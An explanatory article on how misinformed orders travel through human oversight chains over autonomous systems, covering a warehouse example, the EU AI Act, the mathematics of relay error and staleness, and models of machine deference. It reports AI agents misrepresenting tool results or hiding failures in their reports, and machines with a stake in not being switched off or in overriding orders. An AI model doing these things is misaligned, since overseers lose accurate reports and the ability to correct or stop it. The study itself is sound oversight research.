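# Human oversight chains over autonomous AI systems and how misinformed orders propagate through them

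## How an oversight chain works and how an order goes wrong

Autonomous systems, such as warehouse robots, driverless taxis, air-defence missiles and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out work on a computer), perform tasks without a person steering every step. People still supervise these systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

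An oversight chain is the sequence of people, records and machines through which information reaches a supervisor and orders reach an autonomous system. The supervisor is the person with authority to instruct, approve, correct or stop the system. Supervisors seldom see the facts at first hand. They rely on sensors, databases, colleagues and other machines for information, and on further machines to relay their orders. When the information is wrong, a supervisor may give a misinformed order, which is an order from someone entitled to give it that rests on a false, stale or incomplete belief about the facts. A machine with no faults can then do harm by carrying out the order.

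### One order in a warehouse

An invented example shows the links in the chain. At 10:00 a technician enters aisle 7 of a warehouse to repair a rack. She scans her badge at the entrance, and the reader registers one person going in (the observation). The access-control system logs the entry (the record). A separate program draws the floor map on the supervisor's screen (the report), but it copies the access log only every five minutes and last did so at 9:58. At 10:02 the map therefore still shows aisle 7 as empty, and the supervisor believes it.

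He orders robot 12 to fetch a pallet from aisle 7. Fleet-management software turns the order into a route and sends it to the robot. The software is a relay, the term here for any person or machine that passes on a report or order without observing the facts itself. Robot 12 drives in with its mast raised. Its safety scanner halts it when something stands in its path, but the scanner sweeps at shin height and the technician is working from a platform that hangs on the rack, so the robot doesn't stop and its mast strikes the platform.

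The robot sends feedback back to the supervisor. While it drives, it transmits its position and the status "task in progress", so the order appears to be going to plan. After the collision it transmits "mast fault". Neither message shows whether the aisle is empty, so a supervisor who thinks a jammed pallet caused the fault may well tell the robot to try again.

Each component worked as its makers intended. The badge reader registered the right person, the map program copied the log on schedule, and the robot carried out a clear order. But the map did not match the aisle between 10:00 and the next copy at 10:03, and the order came during that interval. Longer chains with the same links are found in air-defence units, robotaxi fleets and the kind of military targeting that preceded the 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab.

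### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this arrangement decades before AI agents existed, partly because they wanted machines to work in places where people could not. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. They paid particular attention to machines that could do part of the job alone, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

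Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later defined supervisory control in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). In his definition, a person interprets events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then pursues automatically. The supervisor's job has six parts: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Sheridan's diagrams show one computer that communicates with the person and one or more others that run the task. A gap in space and time typically separates them, because the communication link is slow or narrow or because one station serves many machines in turn. The five-minute copying interval in the warehouse is a similar gap, though it lies between two databases in one building.

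Sheridan also distinguished how specific an internal model is from whether it is true, a difference that a confident display tends to hide. An internal model is a person's or computer's representation of the state of the world. Sheridan measured the knowledge in a model by how far it narrows the possibilities, whether or not the model is true. Suppose the supervisor is sure that the technician is in one of 16 aisles but knows nothing else about her location. His uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A display that places her in aisle 9 for certain removes all of it. His model then holds 4 bits of knowledge and is as specific as it can be, but it is wrong because she is in aisle 7.

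For the match between a model and the truth Sheridan used the word calibration. One of the two measures in the 1984 report is relative entropy, which strictly speaking measures miscalibration:

C = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to aisle i, and qᵢ is the true one. Since the technician is in aisle 7, q₇ equals 1, every other q is zero, and C equals log₂(1/p₇). The display that shows aisle 9 for certain has p₇ = 0, so C is infinite. A more cautious display might give aisle 9 a probability of one half and aisles 7 and 8 a quarter each. Its knowledge is lower, at 2.5 bits, but its miscalibration is only log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Sheridan noted that under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Real supervisors are not strict Bayesians and do change their minds, but a display that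 rounds "probably aisle 9" up to "aisle 9" still removes the possibility that they would need to reconsider after a later warning.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine must wait for their approval before it acts, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. In the warehouse, an in-the-loop supervisor approves each trip into an aisle. An on-the-loop supervisor lets the fleet software schedule the trips and presses stop if something looks wrong.

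People use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, the person's role was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it was to supply feedback that developers use for further training. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

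Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They reserve "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. "Oversight", in their narrower sense, means governance or review after the event. An alarm that calls a person to a suspicious reading is oversight under their definitions, and it prevents harm only if the person also has a control to operate. An on-the-loop supervisor therefore needs both an alarm and a working stop. In the warehouse, nothing raised an alarm because the map showed an empty aisle and the robot reported normal progress.

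Putting the supervisor in the loop would not have helped, because he would have looked at that map, seen an empty aisle and approved the trip. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that scales of autonomy such as the ten levels focus on who decides and who acts, while the failures that critics report stem largely from orientation, military strategist John Boyd's term for the stage at which a person makes sense of incoming information. They also warn that a person whose only task is to approve a predetermined machine decision gives an automated process the appearance of human oversight.

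Manheim and Homewood accept that approval can be a real safeguard when designers have planned for it and the person can understand the situation and judge it quickly enough. It also gives people a pause in which they might notice a problem. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this pause still helps in heavy use, because people who supervise AI agents approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Their position paper's evidence for this includes users' own accounts, which are better evidence that the problem occurs than of how often it does.

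### Where the error gets in

The five-minute lag is only one way a robot can end up in an occupied aisle. The table lists six, each a variant of the same morning. The last column matters for prevention because a correction has to start wherever accurate information is still available.

| Fault | In the warehouse | Where the correct information still is |
|---|---|---|
| False at the source | The technician scans her badge at the reader for aisle 9 by mistake | Only in the aisle; every record repeats the mistake |
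| Stale | The map program copied the log at 9:58 and she went in at 10:00 | In the access log |
| Lost between systems | Her repair permit is in the maintenance department's database, which has no link to the map | In the permit database |
| Distorted in relay | A shift leader hears "aisle seven" over the radio and types in aisle 11 | With the person who made the call |
| Stripped of its reservations | The log contains "no entries, reader offline since 9:40"; the map shows "empty" | In the log, beside the caveat |
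| Sent to a machine whose situation has changed | The aisle is empty when the supervisor gives the order, but robot 12 charges its battery for ten minutes first and she goes in meanwhile | In records newer than the order |

A stale record is a stored description that was once true and no longer is. Unlike a false record, it will pass an audit of how the entry was made. The offline badge reader is harder to classify because "no entries" is accurate. The map program treated that absence of data as information about the aisle, much as the rounded display presented a probability as a fact.

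Most of these faults look identical to the supervisor. He sees an empty aisle on a screen and cannot tell which fault lies behind it, or whether there is one. He still has good reason to rely on the floor map, because it is nearly always right. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car speedometer, which measures speed better than human perception alone. A floor map likewise covers aisles that no supervisor could watch in person.

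Chains of AI agents have the same faults, losing or distorting information as they relay it. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems in which separate agents plan, execute and evaluate work, and their interaction can bury critical information before any person sees a result. An agent may misrepresent what a software tool returned, or file a report that conceals a failure. When an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and instructs other agents, runs the work, one agent may fail to pass on what another needs, or fail to ask for it. These faults are harder to catch than those in the warehouse when the agent that acted also writes the only account of the action, because there is no separate access log to contradict it.

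A misinformed order differs from other harmful events that resemble it. If the supervisor saw the technician and sent the robot anyway, the order would be malicious. If an intruder sent it with a stolen password, it would be forged. The order "Clear aisle 7" would be ambiguous, since it could mean taking the pallets out or getting the people out. If the supervisor had correctly sent robot 12 to aisle 8 and it drove into aisle 7, the robot would have departed from a sound order. Passwords and digital signatures stop forgeries but not misinformed orders, because a valid signature shows only who sent an order. Making the robot more obedient would prevent the wrong turn into aisle 7 but would not correct the stale map. A case can also be mixed, as when an intruder maliciously alters the floor map and an honest supervisor relies on it to give a misinformed order.

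### Update channels, override rights and verification steps

An update channel delivers new or corrected information to whoever gives or carries out an order. A live feed from the access log to the map would have removed the three-minute lag, and a link to the permit database would have prevented the loss between systems. In the case of the charging robot, an update that reaches only the supervisor's screen still depends on him to notice it and recall the order, so it must also reach the fleet software or the robot before the robot enters the aisle. An update channel would not have helped with the wrongly scanned badge, because it would have delivered the same mistake sooner and to more screens.

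An override right is the authority and practical ability of a person or machine to stop or depart from an order or a machine's action. The supervisor has a stop button, but he has no reason to press it while he believes the aisle is empty. An override would be much more useful to the technician. A cord on her platform that halts any robot in the aisle would work against all six faults, including the false badge entry, because she would act on what she sees rather than on the map. The robot's scanner is an override right held by a machine, and it also works without the map. However, the scanner can stop the robot only for what crosses its beam, and the technician would have only a few seconds to pull the cord, and only if she happened to be facing the right way.

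A verification step is a required check of an order, or of the facts behind it, before action. Many such steps cover only the order itself, such as whether the sender has authority, whether aisle 7 exists and whether robot 12 is free, and the misinformed order passes them all. Asking a second supervisor to confirm adds little if both read the same map. An independent check is a verification step that uses a different source from the one being checked, such as a camera above the aisle or a radio call to the technician. A camera would reveal the wrongly scanned badge, which comparing databases could not. It would still miss the charging case if someone looked at the picture when the supervisor gave the order and not when the robot reached the aisle. A radio call before every trip would slow the warehouse badly, so a manager has to choose which orders to check independently, and nothing on the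 stale map shows that this order needs it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns some of this into duties. The EU AI Act classifies certain systems as high-risk, among them systems for hiring, credit scoring and parts of medicine and education, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be in a position to

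- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid says, or its silence, in place of one's own checking, which psychologists have studied in many experiments;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

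Most of this describes an on-the-loop supervisor with a strong override right. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Users may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, according to the Act's explanatory recital (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

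Article 14 requires two people to verify separately, but it does not require them to consult different sources. Two officers who compare the same poor photograph with the same database entry share any error in that material, so adding a second person does not by itself make the check independent.

A wider limitation of Article 14 is that its requirements centre on the AI system, including its limits, anomalies and output. In the warehouse, the robot behaved normally and the false belief came from an ordinary database. A supervisor who met every requirement could still have sent the robot into aisle 7. The recital comes closer to addressing this problem, since it calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide if, when and how to intervene. How strictly authorities will test compliance is unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements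 in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. For the warehouse, a checklist would record that a stop button exists, while an empirical study would measure how many supervisors stopped the robot when shown a false map.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, which according to The National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed this date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the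 market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The rules for warehouse robots will come through a different law. The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly, and it instructs the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover high-risk AI that is machinery or a safety component of it. According to the European Union's recitals, software that solely optimises performance has no safety function, but the legal definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure or malfunction endangers people. It is debatable whether AI that plans robots' routes from a floor map meets that definition, and a map that refreshes every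 five minutes, as designed, has arguably not malfunctioned.

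## Mathematical models of error in a chain of reports

If their assumptions hold, a few short formulas show how much a longer chain, an older record or a second check changes the odds of a misinformed order like the one in the warehouse example. The formulas come from communications engineering, probability and economics, and most of the ideas are decades older than AI agents. The worked examples use illustrative inputs, not measured ones, to show how the formulas behave.

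### Distortion from relay to relay

In one model, a chain of relays passes along a yes-or-no fact, such as whether aisle 7 is empty. Each relay usually passes it on correctly but reverses it with probability e. Engineers call such a link a binary symmetric channel. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (2021) studies a chain of these links in which errors on different links are independent and each relay's message can depend only on what that relay has received.

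Let Pₙ be the probability that the report is right after n relays. There are two ways for it to be right. Either it was right before and the last relay left it alone, or it was wrong and the last relay happened to reverse it back:

Pₙ = (1 − e)Pₙ₋₁ + e(1 − Pₙ₋₁)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives Pₙ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(Pₙ₋₁ − ½), so each relay shrinks the report's advantage over a coin toss by the same factor. If the original observation was correct, P₀ is 1 and

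Pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With e = 0.05 and n = 5, the power is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and P₅ is about 0.80. Five relays that are each 95% reliable deliver the wrong answer about one time in five. After 20 relays, the report is right 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

For a yes/no fact, the chance that no relay errs is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is slightly lower than the chance that the message arrives correct, because two reversals cancel out. For a message such as an aisle number, 0.77 is the better estimate, because once someone has turned "seven" into "eleven", a second mistake will rarely turn it back.

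Repetition reduces error a good deal. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) analyzes a sender who transmits three copies to a receiver who accepts the majority. The result is wrong only if two or three copies flip, which cuts an error rate of p to 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.7% for p = 0.05. If every relay in the five-link chain worked this way, the final report would be right about 96% of the time. If three separate chains carried the report and the supervisor took a majority only at the end, the figure would be 89%, so correcting errors at each relay is more reliable. Both results require the copies to fail independently. A radio operator who has misread his own notes will repeat the same error in all three copies.

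Repetition protects information that a relay still has. It cannot recover what an earlier relay lost, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this limit exact. Let X be the true state of the aisle, Y the report that reaches a relay and Z the version it passes on. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that learning the other removes. The inequality means that processing a report cannot add information about the facts behind it. The two sides are equal only if the relay loses nothing relevant. If an aisle is equally likely to be empty or occupied, its state carries 1 bit of information. A report of that state retains 0.71 bits after one relay with e = 0.05 and 0.27 bits after five such relays.

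No later relay, however careful or intelligent, can therefore repair a damaged report by working on the report alone. A well-written summary may be easier to read than the message it came from, but it can't contain more information about the aisle. Repairing the report requires a new observation, or at least a source that did not pass through the same relays. Background knowledge counts as such a source. A shift leader who hears "aisle sixty" in a warehouse with 16 aisles will guess that the caller said "sixteen", because he knows the building.

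Real relays violate several of the formula's assumptions. Some are much less reliable than others, and some ask the sender to repeat the message. Relays that use the same software or share the same expectations tend to make the same mistakes, so errors cluster in certain messages. Experimenters can test whether a steady error rate per link is realistic, and some have fitted models to chains of AI agents.

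### Staleness and the age of information

A record can also become wrong while nobody touches it. Suppose that whatever it describes changes at a constant rate of r times a year. Split a period of a years into m short intervals. The chance of no change in any one interval is about 1 − ra/m, and the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − ra/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−ra) as the intervals get shorter. A record that was right at the start is therefore wrong after a years with probability

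1 − exp(−ra)

If one building in a hundred changes use each year, a register of building uses has r = 0.01. For entries that are seven years old, a = 7 and the formula gives 0.068, so about 7 in 100 of them are wrong.

Only the product of r and a matters. If people enter or leave an aisle once an hour on average, a floor map that is five minutes old has a product of 1/12 and is wrong about 8 times in 100. It is slightly less trustworthy than the seven-year-old register. (Since an aisle can fill and empty again, the exact expression is (1 − exp(−2ra))/2, which is the relay formula with time in place of relays. It lowers the figure from 8.0 to 7.7.)

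The constant rate is the weakest assumption here, because changes come in bursts. An average of 1% a year could include a district under redevelopment where the rate is 10%. About half of that district's seven-year-old records would be wrong, and nothing in the register would distinguish the district's records from the rest. The average is also misleading if supervisors send more orders to the places where the most is happening.

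Communications engineers have a measure for how far behind a receiver is. The age of information at time t is

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the time at which the source generated the freshest update that the receiver holds. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which carries the idea over into economics, credits the measure to Kaul, Yates and Gruteser in 2012. According to a survey by Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), *Age of Information*, the original motivation was safety messages between vehicles. Plotted over time, age looks like the teeth of a saw. It grows by one minute every minute and drops when an update arrives, though only to the time that the update spent in transit. The warehouse map, last copied at 9:58, had an age of four minutes when the supervisor gave his order at 10:02.

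For a system in a steady state, Yates and colleagues give the average age as

(E[YT] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y]

where Y is the time between one update and the next, T is the time an update takes to arrive and E stands for the average. A map that copies the log instantly every five minutes has an average age of 2.5 minutes. If each copy takes a minute to arrive, the average rises to 3.5. Irregular updates are worse than the number of updates would suggest. With instant copies and gaps that alternate between one minute and nine, the mean gap is still five minutes but the average age is 4.1, because the map spends most of its time in the long gaps.

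A source that sends updates as fast as it can may create a backlog, so that the receiver gets old messages while newer ones wait. Yates and colleagues explain that in that case, sending updates less often makes the receiver's information fresher. Alerts that a supervisor handles in order of arrival form the same kind of queue.

In the survey, the harm from using old data can also grow at different speeds. The error in estimating a system's state from old data levels off if the system is stable and grows exponentially if it is unstable. The formula 1 − exp(−ra) levels off because the probability that a record is wrong cannot exceed 1, but the consequences of acting on that record may worsen exponentially.

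A record's age is the time since the observation, not since someone last saved the file. If a company moves its records to a new database and the software stamps every row with today's date, seven-year-old entries appear new. A recent record can also be false, as with the badge scanned at the wrong reader.

### Checks that share a source

Suppose that a share p of orders rests on wrong facts, and that k checks follow, each of which catches a share c of the wrong orders that reach it. If the checks are independent, the share that remains is

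p(1 − c)ᵏ

Of 1,000 orders with p = 0.07, c = 0.8 and k = 2, 70 are misinformed. Of those, 14 get past the first check and about 3 get past the second. The value of c is an illustrative guess, not one of the catch rates researchers have measured in daily work.

Now let both checkers consult the same stale record that misled the person who gave the order. The order agrees with the record every time and all 70 go through, even if both checkers are conscientious. More often, a check draws on the shared record in some cases and on something better in others. If s is the share of wrong orders for which all the checks use the faulty source, the remainder is

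p[s + (1 − s)(1 − c)ᵏ]

With s = 0.5, 35 of the misinformed orders go straight through. The checks work normally on the other 35 and miss between one and two of them, so about 36 remain in total.

Adding a third check of the same kind lowers this only from 36.4 to 35.3, and no number of further checks can bring it below 35. Reducing s to one quarter with two checks lowers it to about 20, and a single check that always uses a separate source lowers it to 14. A manager with money for one improvement should therefore find out where the checkers get their information before hiring another checker.

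Even when the sources are separate, the basic formula underestimates how many errors remain, because some are harder to spot than others. Suppose each check catches 98% of the obvious half of the errors and 62% of the subtle half, for an average of 80%. The first check removes nearly all the obvious errors, so most of those that reach the second are subtle. After both checks, about 5 in 1,000 orders are still misinformed, instead of the 3 that the formula gives.

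### Who has to approve

A check can also stop a sound order, and the formulas above don't account for this. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) starts from the observation that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares hierarchies with polyarchies, because the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how these errors combine. In a simple two-person hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both people approve it, whereas in a polyarchy either of them can launch it alone.

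Suppose two reviewers each approve a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If both must approve, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the good proposals pass and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the bad. If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reviewers refuse it, so 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 of the good proposals pass and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 of the bad. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees to this comparison and examines how large they should be and how many members should have to agree. The table includes a committee in which two of three members must approve, and applies all the rates to 1,000 orders, of which 70 are misinformed.

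| Who must approve | Good passed | Bad passed | Of 930 sound orders | Of 70 misinformed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 744 | 21 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.09 | 595 | 6 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.51 | 893 | 36 |
| Two of three | 0.90 | 0.22 | 833 | 15 |

Requiring both approvals blocks about 298 more sound orders than requiring only one, and about 29 more misinformed ones. It is therefore better only if a misinformed order does more than about ten times as much harm as a sound order does good. Missile launch orders easily meet that condition, but most orders involving pallets do not. The committee blocks fewer sound orders and more misinformed ones than a single reviewer does, for the same reason that three copies of a message are more reliable than one. However, every order then needs three reviews, and the 1988 article includes the cost of those reviews in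 the problem it analyzes.

Override rights fit the same scheme. If any of several people can stop an order, it goes ahead only when all of them let it pass, so the arrangement is a hierarchy in this sense even if they are equals on the organisation chart. Giving every worker in the warehouse a stop cord reduces collisions but increases needless stops.

The calculations assume that reviewers judge independently. If both look at the same floor map and apply the same rule, they reach the same verdict, and every row of the table becomes identical to the first. The pass rates may also change once people know about the structure, since a first reviewer who counts on a second has less reason to be strict.

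### Reports inside organisations

The best-known economic model of a long chain of command is by Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. It deals with what he called control loss. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model, a is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In an organisation with n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

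A = aⁿ⁻¹

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 workers at the bottom and each manager handles ten people. It then has five levels, and with a = 0.9 about 66% of the intentions at the top survive. If each manager handled 100 people, there would be only three levels, and 81% would survive if a stayed at 0.9. But a manager with 100 subordinates has less time for each one, and if a fell to 0.81, the flatter organisation would lose its advantage. The same trade-off arises when a company decides how many robots to put under one supervisor.

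Williamson based the model partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a line. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions turned into their opposites. In one series, 18 people redrew an owl, each from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Bartlett noted that participants were often satisfied they had passed on everything important. Williamson held that control loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals. It also occurs because a manager whose organisation grows cannot absorb everything he knew before plus the news from the new parts, so he gives up detail.

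Other economists disputed that the losses must accumulate. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could contain the errors, allowing firms to grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. The data-processing inequality confirms their point about copies, but their objection does not cover a manager who walks down to the shop floor and makes a new observation. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit on size disappears if workers cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this needs "brave additional assumptions" and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981.

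In their own simulation, the quality of communication varies over time. They conclude that the leaders of every organisation eventually lack the information even to diagnose what is wrong. They call this a conjecture that they have shown to be plausible, which is the most a simulation can establish.

So far the errors have been accidental, but the economist Anthony Downs (1964) assumed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some want promotion, some want security and a quiet life, and others are devoted to a particular policy. All of them distort the information they pass up to superiors and the orders they pass down. Under many common conditions these distortions accumulate with each level, so the people at the top may see a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The paper lists these claims as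 hypotheses and leaves out the explanations to save space. Downs developed the theory at book length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

A small change to the relay formula shows why shading is more dangerous than carelessness. If each relay turns "problem" into "no problem" with probability 0.1 and never makes the opposite mistake, then after five relays 59% of problems are still reported as problems, and all good news arrives intact. If problems and good news are equally common, overall accuracy is 0.80, the same as with random errors at 0.05. An audit that measured only accuracy would find no difference between the two chains, although every error in the chain with shading is a problem that the supervisor never hears about.

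Downs recommended redundancy. He argued that top officials need extra channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even if these appear wasteful, to find out how much the official channel distorts information. In the shaded chain, adding a second channel with the same error rate but independent errors would raise the share of problems that get through from 59% to 83%, provided that the supervisor believes whichever report is worse. That rule works only because nobody in this example invents problems. Where false alarms are common, believing the worse report would also stop many sound orders.

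Authority raises a further difficulty, because the person entitled to decide may not be the one who does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a subordinate looks for a worthwhile project and proposes it to a superior, who can investigate as well. A superior who learns the facts picks the project she prefers. One who does not learn them approves the proposal, since she would risk choosing something worse by herself. This rubber-stamping is rational as long as the two sides' interests overlap to some extent. The superior's expected benefit is

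SB + (1 − S)AαB − g(S)

where S and A are the chances that the superior and the subordinate are informed, B is the value of her preferred project, α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's choice, and g(S) is the cost of her effort. If she gets to the facts in 10 cases out of 100 and the subordinate does so in 90, he has real authority in 81 cases and she has it in 10. In the remaining 9 neither knows enough and nothing happens.

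In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more subordinates investigates each proposal less. She also investigates less when decisions are urgent, and if she trusts a subordinate enough, she approves his proposals without any investigation. A subordinate whose interests differ from hers may withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. Weak supervision also has a benefit, since subordinates make more effort when they expect less interference, and the best-run firm in the model is always somewhat overloaded. This conclusion assumes that projects are at worst unprofitable. Aghion and Tirole mention that if a project could do real damage, even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority to demand verifiable evidence that it will not do so before she approves it.

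Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of how often a supervisor overrules proposals need correction as a measure of real authority, because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail.

The model fits misinformed orders poorly in that nobody in it holds a false belief. Each person either learns the facts perfectly or learns nothing and knows it, and an uninformed subordinate prefers to admit his ignorance and recommend doing nothing. The warehouse supervisor with a stale map wrongly counts himself as informed, so he would use his formal authority with confidence, even to overrule a subordinate who had just come from aisle 7.

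## When a machine should follow, question or refuse an order

In aisle 7, Robot 12 could only carry out its order or halt if the scanner detected an obstacle. A more capable machine could compare an order with its own information, then carry it out, ask about it or refuse it. A machine defers when it waits for a human decision and acts on that instead of its own judgement. To find out when deference gives the best result, researchers have built small game-theoretic models in which a person and a machine share a goal but have different information.

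### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. They were responding to the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes the original off-switch game before extending it. The machine can take a particular action at once, turn itself off, or wait. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or turns the machine off. Both receive the same payoff, which is u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not. Only the person knows u, because it depends on what she wants.

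A rational person allows the action only when u is positive, so the machine can expect these average payoffs:

- act at once: E[u]
- turn itself off: 0
- wait: E[max(u, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever u could turn out either positive or negative. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to u = 10 and a 40% chance to u = −10. The expected value of acting at once is 2, while the expected value of waiting is 6, because the person stops the action if u = −10.

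Real people make mistakes, and a small extension of the example shows how much this matters. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, and let the person make the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting at once is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε, so waiting is better than acting when

ε < 1 − p

Under the formula, the machine should wait as long as the person's error rate is lower than its own doubt. A machine with 40% doubt waits even for someone who is wrong one time in three, while a machine with 1% doubt acts without consulting someone who is wrong one time in fifty. Because the formula uses the machine's own estimate of p, unjustified confidence reduces deference just as much as real knowledge does.

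### Inferring preferences from orders

In the off-switch game the person only approves or stops what the machine proposes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives direct orders and decides each time whether to follow them. The person knows what she values and the robot does not, but it can learn from her orders. Those orders are not always the best ones for her own purposes. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to

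exp(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is the value of the action to her and β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she always gives the best order, and as β grows her orders become random. With β = 2 and two possible actions, she orders the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 2 points and 95% of the time if it is better by 6. Costly slips are therefore rarer than trivial ones.

A robot can use this pattern to tell a mistaken order from one that reflects a preference. If a supervisor has chosen the smooth route over the bumpy shortcut for thirty loads of glass, then orders the shortcut for the next one, the robot may conclude that she pressed the wrong button. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot can expect to produce by acting on its estimate of her preferences instead of following her order. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so a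 robot that always obeys cannot do better than the person instructing it.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot acts on the average of the preferences that remain plausible given a person's orders so far. On average, this robot never does worse than one that obeys literally, and the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn that person's preferences because the orders are noisier evidence.

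All of this assumes that the robot's model covers everything the supervisor might care about. Suppose the model includes only speed, and the robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast. Fast is best if the supervisor likes speed and slow is best if she dislikes it, so medium speed is never the best choice in the model, and the robot will never follow an order to drive at that speed. It treats every such order as a mistake, even if she has a good reason for it, such as a fragile load and a tight deadline.

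Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed too often but still outperformed robots that simply obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

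The paper also proposes a safeguard for a robot that estimates a person's preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences under which the orders it has received were most probable. Such a robot will follow a person's first order as long as some preference in its model could make that order the best one. It can therefore obey the first ten orders unconditionally while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would have rejected many of them, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the version without the safeguard when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

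This work deals with slips rather than misinformed orders, because in its model the person and the robot both see the true state of the world and she errs only in what she orders. A robot that had learned perfectly that the warehouse supervisor wants nobody hurt would still have driven into aisle 7 if it relied on the same floor map. The supervisor may also know something the robot doesn't. If someone phones him to report a wet floor in aisle 9 and he orders a long detour, a robot whose model doesn't include wet floors may take the detour for a mistake and drive through aisle 9. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

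### When each side knows something the other does not

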